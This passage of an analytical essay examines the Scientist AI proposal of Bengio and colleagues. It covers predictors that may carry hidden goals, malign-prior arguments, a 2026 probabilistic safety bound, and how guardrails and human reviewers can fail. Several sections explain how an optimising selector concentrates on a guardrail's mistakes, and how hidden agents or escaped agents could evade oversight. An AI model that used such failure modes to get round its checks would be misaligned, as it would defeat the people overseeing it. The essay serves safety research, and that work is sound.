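The designers therefore have to say which alterations are acceptable, which raises the same difficulty as specifying what an agent must not do. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bengio and colleagues say it appears impossible to define morally wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. They want a guardrail to consider several plausible interpretations of a rule, which would help with borderline cases, but a cautious guardrail would still block some legitimate experiments.

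Treating the AI's computations as external to the world has a clearer benefit. If nothing in the imagined world can switch the system off or change its code, no experiment can score higher by protecting the system. But the real computer can still be switched off. Suppose it records the sensor readings and shares an electrical circuit with the greenhouse's heat lamps. To find out whether the lamps are drying the soil, the selector might propose switching off the circuit overnight. The system would predict a full night of readings, but the computer would lose power and record nothing.

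## The reply that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals

Careful framing can't correct a predictor that has a goal of its own. The proponents reply that training is very unlikely to produce one. In 2025 they argued that theories containing hidden agents are too long and require too much computation. In 2026 they added a mathematical bound on the chance of getting a dangerous neural network.

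### The price of a hidden agent

The predictor averages over many theories, some of which might fit the data and also contain instructions to pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect such theories to have little influence.

One reason is that instructions for an agent make a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its prior. Ten extra bits divide the prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agent would probably need many more. In the greenhouse example, a version of the fungus theory might have ten extra bits that slant its predictions toward digging. If both versions fit the data equally well, the longer one has 1/1,025 of their combined weight, so it can shift their average prediction by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

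The other reason is that a network with limited computing power approximates computationally demanding theories badly, so they appear to fit the data worse. Working out a long-term plan to take over would also use capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect an agentic theory to lose weight on both counts, though they say that this threat needs more research.

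Ten yes-or-no observations can cancel the factor of 1,024 if the longer theory predicts each one with certainty and the shorter theory gives each one even odds. So the penalty is decisive only against an agent that does nothing to explain the data. A small weight for each theory with an agent also doesn't guarantee a small weight for all such theories together. There are 1,024 different strings of ten bits, and if all of them were valid additions to the fungus theory, their combined weight would equal that of the original, though few of them would encode an agent, and those agents might want different things.

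A hidden goal may also require fewer extra bits than it seems. If Raymond D is right that learning to predict agents also teaches a system how they could achieve their goals, a good predictor of human behaviour already represents planning in some form. A hidden goal might then need only enough extra bits to direct that planning towards a different goal, though nobody has measured how many that would take. It would also use little computation if it affected the system's predictions only rarely.

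### Agents that come free with a simple theory

Bengio and colleagues trace the worry about hidden agendas to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argued that some very short theories already contain agents, so nobody has to add one. The laws of physics, for example, might fit on a few pages, yet a universe that follows them can produce people.

Christiano was writing about the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealised starting point for predicting any sequence of data. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length. The prior includes every program that outputs a sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere relies on this prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe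 output exactly the data that person has seen so far, followed by a false prediction when it matters.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes such a moment. People ask a predictor what somebody in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that they can use the conclusions without waiting. A program controlled by hostile beings could match every earlier sensor reading, leaving no warning in its record, and then supply its own text in answer to this question.

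The dispute has continued for years. LessWrong's index of the debate, *malign prior arguments*, includes a 2022 post in which Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but calls this "not a big deal", and a 2024 post in which David Matolcsi presents the argument as a special case of a simpler one.

Some of the disagreement is about whether the beings could carry out the attack. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, says the argument never made sense to him. He points out that the beings would have to understand the prior well enough to control its predictions, with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A commenter on that post answers that gaps like this are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ widely in efficiency, but accepts that the hostile program must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor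 considering it.

That concession helps Scientist AI. A real network can't simulate a universe to find out what its inhabitants would do, and in the 2025 argument, heavy computation already counts against a theory. The attack would need a theory that predicts the beings' output without simulating their whole history.

Others have asked whether it would be a mistake to believe such a prior. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, recalls thinking that the universal prior is simply correct. On that view, if it assigns substantial probability to being in a simulation whose operators will interfere, then we should too, and this does not count as an attack. He has since changed his mind "somewhat". A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests treating the problem as one of decision theory: if people refuse to do what the simulators want, the simulators gain nothing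 by interfering. The same thread includes the obvious objection that people need a model of the situation to make a decision, and the model comes from the prior. A further difficulty for Scientist AI is that its predictor is supposed only to report probabilities, so people or the scaffold would have to refuse.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If a malicious agent became the leading explanation for the data, people could discover this by asking the predictor for its explanations. The system would also become more cautious, because a theory with a malicious agent in it assigns a high probability to the harm that agent would do.

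This reply works well against an agent inside the world that the theory describes, such as a saboteur in the greenhouse. It is weaker against Christiano's beings, who choose what the theory predicts. If they want the plant dug up, they can make their theory give digging a low probability of harm. The 2026 safety theorem doesn't help, because a predictor that perfectly matched a corrupted posterior would have no error, and that posterior might well rate digging as safe. The defence against malign theories therefore depends on the choice of prior and the amount of computation required.

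### The 2026 bound

The 2026 theorem is about the trained network and doesn't depend on the network's goals. Bengio and colleagues define danger by the effects of using the predictor. They choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and compare its probability when the system releases the predictor's answers that its guardrail doesn't block with its probability when the system withholds every answer. A predictor is *dangerous* if releasing those answers raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe.

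The log-odds of a probability p are log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. Suppose H has probability 0.001 if the system withholds everything and 0.01 if it releases the answers. The log-odds then rise by 2.3, so the predictor counts as dangerous if the limit is 1. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, so a predictor can't pass the test by predicting that it isn't dangerous.

Under this definition, a predictor with a hidden goal is safe if the goal leads to no harm, while errors that happen to add up to H make a predictor dangerous even if it has no goal.

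The theorem also needs a way to compare predictors of similar quality. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is zero only for the exact posterior. A *loss band* is the set of all predictors whose loss falls within the same narrow range. The bound uses two quantities:

- *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when networks have random settings.
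- *C_bad* is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The following table uses invented numbers to show how this works.

| Loss band | Dangerous per billion before training | Dangerous per billion after training | Increase | Share of trained predictors |
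|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 times | 1% |
| Middle | 1 | 50 | 50 times | 9% |
| Low | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 times | 90% |

Here R_shell is one in a billion, from the middle band, and C_bad is 1,000, from the low band. The theorem therefore limits the chance of a dangerous predictor to one in a million. The actual chance is about 455 in a billion, which is the average of the "after training" column weighted by the last column.

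The proof is the same calculation in general form. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of these fractions, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1. If it were 1,000, the risk would stay low even over a long project. A research cycle that trained 20 predictors in turn would have at most a one in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous one, provided the same conditions held in every round.

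Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is algebraic once the condition on C_bad is assumed. Formally, that condition requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach a predictor that was impossible at the start. The safety claim needs the product of C_bad and R_shell to be small, which the theorem doesn't establish. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". This is a fair summary as long as readers remember that nobody has shown a real system meets those conditions.

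Readers who reject the condition on C_bad can use a simpler result in the paper. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. But real training always stops short of the posterior, and this result doesn't establish how close the predictor must get to be safe.

The posterior's safety is a further assumption, because answers that are each acceptable alone can together make H much more likely. Suppose H starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and the system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of H by 0.05. If these increases add, the probability of H rises to about 1.5%.

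### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful replies to each, and that the predictor would have to wrongly judge every reply safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

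Independence is a poor assumption for neural networks, because the same parameters produce all the answers. A network that had learned to treat gradual emotional influence as harmless would make most of those 10,000 errors together. If one network in a million had this bias, about one in a million would be dangerous. A consistent misunderstanding would be enough to cause this, even without a hidden goal. The paper accepts that a systematic misunderstanding in the direction of H would be dangerous, but expects such cases to be rare too.

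Requiring a predictor to explain its answers also makes a hidden goal harder to sustain. In the greenhouse, suppose a predictor with a hidden goal reported a 0.3 chance of recovery instead of 0.48. It could keep its explanation consistent by lowering the probability of dry soil from 0.4 to 0.14, but that would conflict with the evidence from the spots on the leaves, and training would penalise the error. The predictor would have to give false answers to other questions too, and each one would add to the loss.

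This obstacle is smaller for quick answers that the network gives without an explanation. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations. They reply that a hidden agent of this kind would still have to make coordinated errors to cause harm, so their rarity argument would apply to it.

An appendix puts that argument in geometric terms. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question. The arrow's length represents how wrong the predictor is overall, and its direction represents which questions the predictor gets wrong. Predictors in one loss band have arrows of about the same length. A predictor is dangerous only if a large enough share of its error lies in the directions that matter for H. When there are very many directions, a random arrow almost never points that way.

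Suppose that there are d directions and a fraction r of them matter for H. If all directions are equally likely, the probability that those directions contain a share v or more of the arrow's squared length is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/r) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − r))]),

for any v larger than r. With a million directions, of which 10,000 matter, a random arrow has on average 1% of its squared length in them. The probability that it has 2% or more is below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. For 50% or more, it is below about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

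If harmful errors must reach a certain size to cause H, dangerous predictors should become rarer as the loss falls. This follows from the formula, though the paper doesn't draw the conclusion. A predictor with little error overall can cause H only if harmful errors make up much of that error, so v has to be larger.

The full bound in the appendix also includes terms that work against safety. Many different patterns of error might lead to H, and the initial settings or the training might favour some of them. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the number of patterns to grow roughly with the number of directions that matter for H, which is 10,000 in this example. If the logarithm were only a fifth of that, there would be e²⁰⁰⁰ patterns, enough to cancel the bound in the 2% case, whose exponent is about −1,957. The bound in the 50% case would still hold easily, since its exponent is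 about −807,000. The result therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the errors have to be, which nobody knows for a realistic harm.

### From random networks to trained ones

A random network almost never predicts well. Suppose that one in 10²⁰ random networks has low loss, and that one in 10²² has low loss and is also dangerous. These dangerous networks are extremely rare among random networks, but they make up 1% of the low-loss band. Since R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, it would be at least 1%, and the theorem would guarantee very little.

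Comparing predictors within a band is therefore the right approach, and it keeps the argument from treating dangerous predictors as rare merely because good predictors are rare. But it also means that typical random networks provide almost no evidence about R_shell in the bands that matter. The relevant networks are the random ones that predict very well by pure luck, and nobody can collect a sample of those.

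In the LessWrong thought experiment, someone tries random settings for a network until it performs well. If such a network would be no safer than a trained one, dangerous predictors may not be so rare among random networks with low loss.

The geometric argument suggests that dangerous predictors are rare at low loss, but its simple form assumes that errors are equally likely to point in every direction. That probably isn't true of low-loss networks. They avoid the errors that raise the loss most, so their remaining errors tend to lie in "flat" directions, which barely affect the loss. If the errors that matter for H also lie in flat directions, dangerous predictors could be common even at low loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the exponent that makes them rare "can collapse".

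To prevent this, they require safety questions to make up at least a fixed share of training. The rule applies to these questions as a whole, so any one of them may still count for very little. Suppose a trillion safety questions share 10% of the training equally. Then 10,000 of them make up only a billionth of the training, and if a predictor gets all 10,000 badly wrong, the effect on its loss could be too small to notice.

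Even if R_shell is small, training might favour the dangerous members of a band. The proponents argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariance gives training no signal that points toward harm. Training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something the training algorithm responds to, such as how steeply the loss changes. This seems a good reason not to expect training to select predictors because they are dangerous.

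It doesn't give a value for C_bad, however. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the related problem of which model training will produce when several behave identically. The answer depends on the algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions more easily than others, and the draft agrees that researchers understand these biases poorly. Training might favor predictors with hidden goals by accident. For example, it might easily find a general ability to plan, because that ability could improve predictions about many agents at once, and a predictor could also use it to pursue a hidden goal. No one knows whether this would multiply the dangerous fraction by ten or by a billion.

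The argument for a small R_shell also depends on where training starts. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. If developers used one anyway to save time and money, the "random" starting network would already have learned from human text and might have picked up human drives. Dangerous predictors might not be rare among such networks, and the argument would no longer apply.

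### Harm that takes only a few errors

The paper restricts its argument to harms that require many or very large errors in safety judgements. The chatbot had to get 10,000 replies past the predictor because each reply did only a little damage, but a single experiment can do far more.

Suppose a selector can propose experiments on a dangerous virus. A predictor with the hidden goal of getting one approved would have to overstate what the experiment would reveal and understate its danger, which might take only a few wrong answers. If it took two, and the errors were independent, the same illustrative error rate of one in 100 would produce both in one predictor in 10,000. With a C_bad of 1,000, the bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor would then be 10%.

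A defender could answer that calling such an experiment safe would be a very large error, and that very large errors should also be rare. This is plausible if the posterior assigns a clearly high probability to harm. It is less convincing for a new kind of experiment about which the data provide little information, because a fairly small error could then move the estimated risk from just above the guardrail's limit to just below it.

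The rarity argument is more convincing against a predictor that tries to steer a laboratory gradually. To push a research programme toward a weapon through hundreds of harmless-looking experiments, the predictor would have to slant many estimates consistently without contradicting its other estimates. The argument is therefore weakest when the selector can propose experiments that are dangerous on their own. Restricting the range of experiments, as the 2025 paper suggests for narrow systems, would also strengthen the 2026 argument.

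### Testing a trained predictor

The 2026 paper contains no results from a trained predictor. It mentions a 2022 system that used GFlowNets to infer causal structure as an early implementation of training toward a posterior, but that system is far from a general predictor that answers questions in natural language. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under development. LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment on a trained Scientist AI predictor by then, and there seems to have been no detailed independent review of the theorem.

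Money may have been one obstacle. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that the two countries' governments had committed C$300 million to LawZero, which said it needed computing power to pursue its research at scale. The plan includes a dedicated computing facility in Canada.

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claims. Researchers would train many networks independently, record the bands their final losses fall in, and search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding only a few would be weaker evidence against it, because a determined search can turn up extremely rare examples.

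Finding no dangerous predictors would prove little unless researchers tested a very large number. To be 95% confident that at most one trained predictor in a million is dangerous, they would need to test about three million without finding a dangerous one. To show in the same way that R_shell is at most one in a billion, they would need about three billion random networks from each loss band, including the low-loss bands where they can't find any. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly, and that experiments like these can show that R_shell isn't small but can't, on their own, establish that it is.

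Researchers could still run useful experiments on small networks long before anyone builds a full Scientist AI. The paper suggests comparing networks with equal loss to see whether anything available to the training algorithm, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. Researchers could use a stand-in for danger, such as whether a network underestimates a known hazard. A strong link would suggest that training can concentrate on dangerous predictors, in which case C_bad might be large.

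Another proposal is to fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. This would take much less compute than training from scratch. But a good result would provide little evidence about R_shell, because the test would start with the kind of network that the rarity argument excludes.

Researchers could also check whether a predictor distinguishes "the gardener said that the roots have a fungus" from "the roots have a fungus", and whether its answers stay the same when they rephrase or translate the question. Failing these tests would show that the predictor is unreliable, whether or not it has goals. But a predictor could pass them and still have a goal that affects its answers only in rare situations the tests didn't include.

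## The reply that guardrails and people contain the agency that remains

Even if the predictor is perfectly honest, the selector still pushes toward whatever its score rewards. The proponents accept this in their remaining reply. They put any agency the system needs into explicit code, use the predictor to check what that code proposes, and leave people to carry out the experiments. They concede more to the hidden-agent objection here than in their other replies, because this reply doesn't require the complete system to be a non-agent.

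### From research without agents to agency in the scaffold

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that scientific research does not require agents, even when it involves experiments. As evidence they cited the research cycle, in which the guardrail played only a small part, filtering out dangerous or unethical proposals.

By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had changed their emphasis, writing that any agency the system requires, for creative thought for example, belongs in auditable scaffold code. The scaffold may even get proposals from an untrusted AI agent and use the predictor to check them. They accept that the resulting system may be agentic although the predictor isn't.

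Under the proponents' Requirement 5.19, every choice the scaffold makes must follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include accuracy on fixed data, results on fixed test suites, and the predictor's estimates of harm. Information gain isn't among their examples, but the list is open-ended and auditors could easily inspect its formula.

The selector that learns from this formula is harder to audit because it is a neural network. Its score is explicit, but how it arrives at a proposal isn't. A laboratory could come closer to the requirement by having the network suggest 100 experiments, then using ordinary code to rescore them and choose among them. Auditors could check that final choice, but they still wouldn't know why the network suggested those 100 and not others.

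Even if the selector met the requirement, the 2026 guarantee wouldn't cover it, because Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds. They say the requirement is enough for their own analysis, but leave open what every acceptable scaffold would have to satisfy. The proof therefore covers the component with the least agency, and the guardrail and the people have to contain the rest.

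### How the guardrail decides

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that a predictor should make a good guardrail because judging whether an action could harm people requires only prediction, not an agent. He compared the arrangement to a prison, where the guard must be honest even if the prisoner is deceptive.

The 2025 guardrail generates the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposal violates at least one of them, and rejects the proposal if that probability is above a threshold.

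Suppose the greenhouse has a rule against damaging plants. The owner may have meant that no plant should die (probability 0.7) or that no plant should suffer lasting damage (0.3). Digging up the wilted plant would kill it with probability 0.1 and do lasting damage, including death, with probability 0.6. Averaged over the two readings, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.25. The chance of violating at least one reading is 0.6, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.3 would block the digging if it used this figure, but not if it used the average.

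This caution can make the guardrail too strict. If it also considered a reading of the rule on which disturbing the soil counts as damage, it would block every dig. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues let the posterior represent the ambiguity, so an alarming reading seems to count only in proportion to its probability. That would make the later guardrail more permissive about ambiguous rules.

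A similar choice arises when the rule is clear but the facts aren't. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, which nobody knows. They proposed searching for theories that are still plausible given the data and predict a lot of harm, and rejecting actions based on those predictions.

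In the greenhouse, suppose digging would spread disease with probability 0.3 if the roots have a fungus and 0.01 if the soil is dry. The posterior average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.184. The cautious estimate is 0.3, and the real risk can't exceed it if one of the two theories is true. But suppose there were also a third theory, with a probability of 1%, under which digging is certain to spread disease. The cautious estimate would rise to 1 unless the designers had ruled out theories that improbable, while the average would rise by less than one percentage point.

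The 2026 rule compares releasing an output with withholding it, as the definition of a dangerous predictor does, but for one output at a time. For a harmful event H, the guardrail calculates

rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate, c is the context, which can include earlier questions, and "logit" means the log-odds. The scaffold withholds the output if the rise is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues define the rule for the predictor's answers, but a laboratory could apply it to experiments by treating "release" as handing a proposal to the staff.

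If H is an outbreak of disease in the greenhouse, and handing over the proposal would raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the proposal. But the same threshold allows much larger increases in probability when the danger is already high. If an outbreak had a 20% chance anyway, the rule would allow a proposal that raised it to 29%. Designers who care about the number of extra outbreaks would need a second limit, on the increase in the probability itself.

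Comparing with "withhold" also assumes that withholding is safe, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it sometimes isn't. If a guardrail held back a frost warning, the owner could lose every plant. Experiments are usually easier, since a laboratory can decline to start one. But stopping an experiment halfway may be worse than continuing, for instance if patients in a drug trial would suddenly lose their treatment. The scaffold therefore needs a safe default for each stage of an experiment.

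To keep many small increases in risk from adding up to a large one, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. If the budget allowed a total relative rise of 100% over 100 experiments, and the rises added, each experiment could raise the risk by 1%. The predictor would then have to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.101% risk, which would be hard for a new kind of experiment.

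### When selection finds the guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail that is right nearly all the time can still fail often, because the selector doesn't choose at random from the proposals that pass. Suppose there are 10,000 experiments, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 of the harmful ones and none of the others. Each harmful experiment would yield 1 bit of information and each harmless one 0.1 bits. The table shows how often the selector would choose a harmful experiment.

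| How the selector samples | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 0.01% |
| In proportion to the gain | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Gain squared | 50% | 1% |
| Gain cubed | 91% | 9.2% |
| Gain to the fourth power | 99% | 50% |
| Always the highest gain | 100% | 100% |

With proportional sampling, the guardrail makes a harmful choice about 90 times less likely. With fourth-power sampling, the same guardrail only halves the chance, because the selector favours high scores and the one harmful experiment that the guardrail missed is the only high-scoring experiment left. This happens even though nobody has trained the selector to evade anything. If harmful experiments were no more informative than harmless ones, the chance would be 0.01% for any of the powers.

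Over 100 independent draws, even a proportional selector would have a 10% chance of choosing the missed experiment at least once.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining the harmful event well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that their definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not the predictor's training. That is reasonable for the predictor, which isn't searching for anything the definition fails to cover. But a selector does apply optimisation pressure, and the sharper its sampling, the more pressure the definition has to withstand.

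The pressure would grow if the selector learned from the guardrail's decisions. Suppose it found 100 different descriptions of the missed experiment, and all of them passed. Proportional sampling would then choose one of them 9.2% of the time, the same as the rate without any guardrail. Designers can avoid encouraging this by keeping the guardrail's decisions out of the selector's training and using them only to filter finished proposals.

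They could also cap the score. If no experiment could score more than 0.1 bits, the experiment the guardrail missed would be no more likely to be chosen than any other, but the selector could no longer favour unusually informative experiments. Having people review the highest-scoring proposals that pass the guardrail would sacrifice less. In this example, the reviewers would find the guardrail's one mistake at the top of the list.

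### One predictor in both roles

The selector and the guardrail both rely on the predictor's probabilities, so critics can object that its errors affect both. If heating a certain soil releases a toxic gas but the predictor assigns this a low probability, the selector may propose heating the soil and the guardrail will allow it.

Using the same predictor for the selector and the guardrail has an advantage, though. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a more capable AI might get around it. The selector gets most of its knowledge from the shared predictor, so it's less likely than an outside agent to understand a hazard that the guardrail can't.

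An honest predictor also assigns a higher probability of harm to many of the experiments that the selector rates as most informative. Suppose two equally likely theories disagree about whether heating the soil will release the gas. Heating it would be very informative, but the probability of harm would be about one half, so the guardrail would block the experiment. This protection fails when none of the theories includes the gas, because the experiment can then look safe and still look informative for some other reason.

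The 2025 proposal would add redundancy by having another instance of Scientist AI check the first. How much this helps depends on what "another instance" means. An exact copy would give the same answers. A separately trained network would make different random errors, but it would still lack whatever was missing from the data both were trained on.

Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals, half because of gaps in its data and half because of random training errors. Adding a second guardrail, trained separately on the same data, would reduce the misses to about 0.5%. If all the errors were independent, the misses would fall to 0.01%. A guardrail trained on different data, or a specialist who knows about the gas, would therefore reduce misses more than another network trained on the same data.

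Another defence is to lower the threshold when the predictor's estimate is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues suggest using confidence intervals for errors that come from limited computing power. In 2026, they proposed that future work develop a separate estimator of the guardrail's error. Both should help with hazards that the system can identify as poorly estimated, but less with hazards that its estimates leave out.

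### What people add

How much protection people add by running the experiments depends on whether they can tell a harmful proposal from a harmless one.

The fourth-power selector in the table picks the harmful experiment half the time despite the guardrail. If reviewers reject 90% of its harmful proposals and 5% of its harmless ones, only 9.5% of the experiments they approve will be harmful. But if reviewers can't tell the two kinds apart because the proposals are too technical, and they reject 5% of each, half of the approved experiments will still be harmful, even though the review makes the process look safer.

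The proponents reply that people won't have to judge proposals unaided. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any part of an explanation and ask why each argument is justified, as scientists do in peer review. A reviewer could ask why the system predicts that digging will be harmless, learn that the prediction assumes the fungus can't spread through the air, and check that assumption with a plant pathologist.

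This is much better than approving a bare instruction. But Bengio and colleagues expect the network's quick intuitive answers to remain hard to interpret unless somebody asks for progressively more detail, and busy reviewers may not ask. The explanations also come from the same predictor as the risk estimate, so while they can expose a bad assumption, they're less likely to reveal a hazard that the predictor has left out.

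People can help even when they can't evaluate a proposal in advance. A technician who smells gas can stop the experiment, and staff have more time to notice a worrying pattern when a laboratory runs three experiments a day than when it runs hundreds. These benefits come from people being present and working slowly, so a laboratory loses them if it replaces its technicians with robots, even if somebody still approves every proposal.

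### Honest answers that recommend an agent

Some critics worry more about correct answers than about errors. Someone who asks how to cure a cancer may receive an honest plan that includes building an AI agent to find the cure.

The predictor returns probabilities, so a scaffold would have to compare them to produce a plan. Suppose it queries the predictor for the probability of a cure within ten years under each of three plans, and gets 0.1 for ordinary clinical trials, 0.2 for trials guided by a narrow AI, and 0.4 for an autonomous agent that runs its own laboratories. All three estimates could be accurate. A scaffold that ranks plans by their chance of success would recommend the agent, even though the predictor had no preference for one and the person using it didn't want one.

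Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that when a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, asking for plans may amount to searching for loopholes in those rules. Their remedy is the guardrail, which estimates how much harm the plan would cause as well as whether it would work. An honest predictor should be useful here because it has no incentive to understate the dangers of an agent it has just rated highly. Bengio contrasts this with using today's agents for AI research, where a deceptive system might build back doors into its successors.

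However, the guardrail can only check for harms its designers have specified. One of the 2026 examples of a harmful event is the deployed Scientist AI system itself taking actions that reduce people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. If a hospital built a separate agent on the system's advice and that agent escaped, this wording might not cover the escape. Another example, about one actor accumulating too much power or wealth, explicitly includes third parties. Designers who want protection from dangerous advice would have to define every harm that broadly.

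The selector could raise the same issue through an experiment. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. If the evidence left a particular design equally likely to be safe or dangerous, running it might yield a full bit of information, which would make it one of the most attractive experiments available. A working guardrail should block it easily, because the posterior gives disaster a probability of one half. The guardrail would have more trouble with a long series of smaller experiments that each made such an agent slightly easier to build.

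### The pressure to automate

Human review is also slow. If an experiment takes one hour and its review takes eight, a laboratory that drops the review can run nine times as many experiments. The incentive to drop it grows as the selector improves, because reviewers will find fewer reasons to reject its proposals and their work will look more like an unnecessary delay.

In their case against the current direction of AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that are more agentic and autonomous, and therefore more dangerous. Bengio also points to a large commercial incentive to build systems that can plan over long periods, because replacing workers requires them. The same incentives would apply to a company using Scientist AI. It could start with people reviewing every experiment, move to spot checks, and finally connect the selector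 to a robotic laboratory, all without changing the predictor.

Competition could also weaken the guardrail. Experiments in poorly understood areas tend to be the most informative and the hardest to certify as safe, so a cautious guardrail will often block the proposals a company most wants to try. The company could then raise the threshold with a single edit. An audit would reveal the change but wouldn't prevent it unless the auditors had the authority to object.

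Critics also conclude that a laboratory using Scientist AI will fall behind those whose AI systems can explore freely. They argue that a system learns what causes what by acting, and that records alone often can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. The research cycle overcomes much of this problem, because the selector can propose an experiment that would settle the question. But this restores some of the agency the design was supposed to avoid, and human review still makes the cycle slower than an automated rival.

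Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have a technical solution to competition, and say that legislation, legal incentives and international treaties are also needed. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems can provide many of the benefits of AI. This is plausible for benefits that don't depend on speed, such as a better understanding of a disease, but less convincing when two companies are racing to patent the same drug.

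### Agents built on the predictor

Bengio has always presented the non-agentic predictor as more than a replacement for agents. He began his April 2025 talk by saying that the path to safe agents might start with AI that isn't agentic. Later he described non-agentic systems as possible "building blocks for systems that are safe, including agentic ones". In their paper from two months earlier, he and his co-authors suggested that the world might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one.

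A developer could put the predictor around an existing agent as a guardrail, or use it from the agent's training onwards. Bengio and colleagues would use it during training to suggest changes and generate stress tests, and afterwards to check every action. They say more research is needed to establish whether this could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. Such an agent could deliberately look for the guardrail's mistakes, whereas the selector in the example with 10,000 experiments finds them only when they happen to score well.

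The other way is to build the agent from the predictor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a Scientist AI "turned into an agent", together with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for stronger guarantees. Such an agent would get its forecasts from an honest predictor, and its goal would be written in the scaffold, where auditors could read it. The predictor and selector already form a simple agent of this kind, whose goal is information gain.

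An agent with a readable goal can still be dangerous, because its designers might choose a bad goal, or a reasonable one that becomes harmful when the agent pursues it hard enough. But auditors could at least object to a written goal. The 2026 paper lists safety cases for agentic scaffolds (structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use) as future work.
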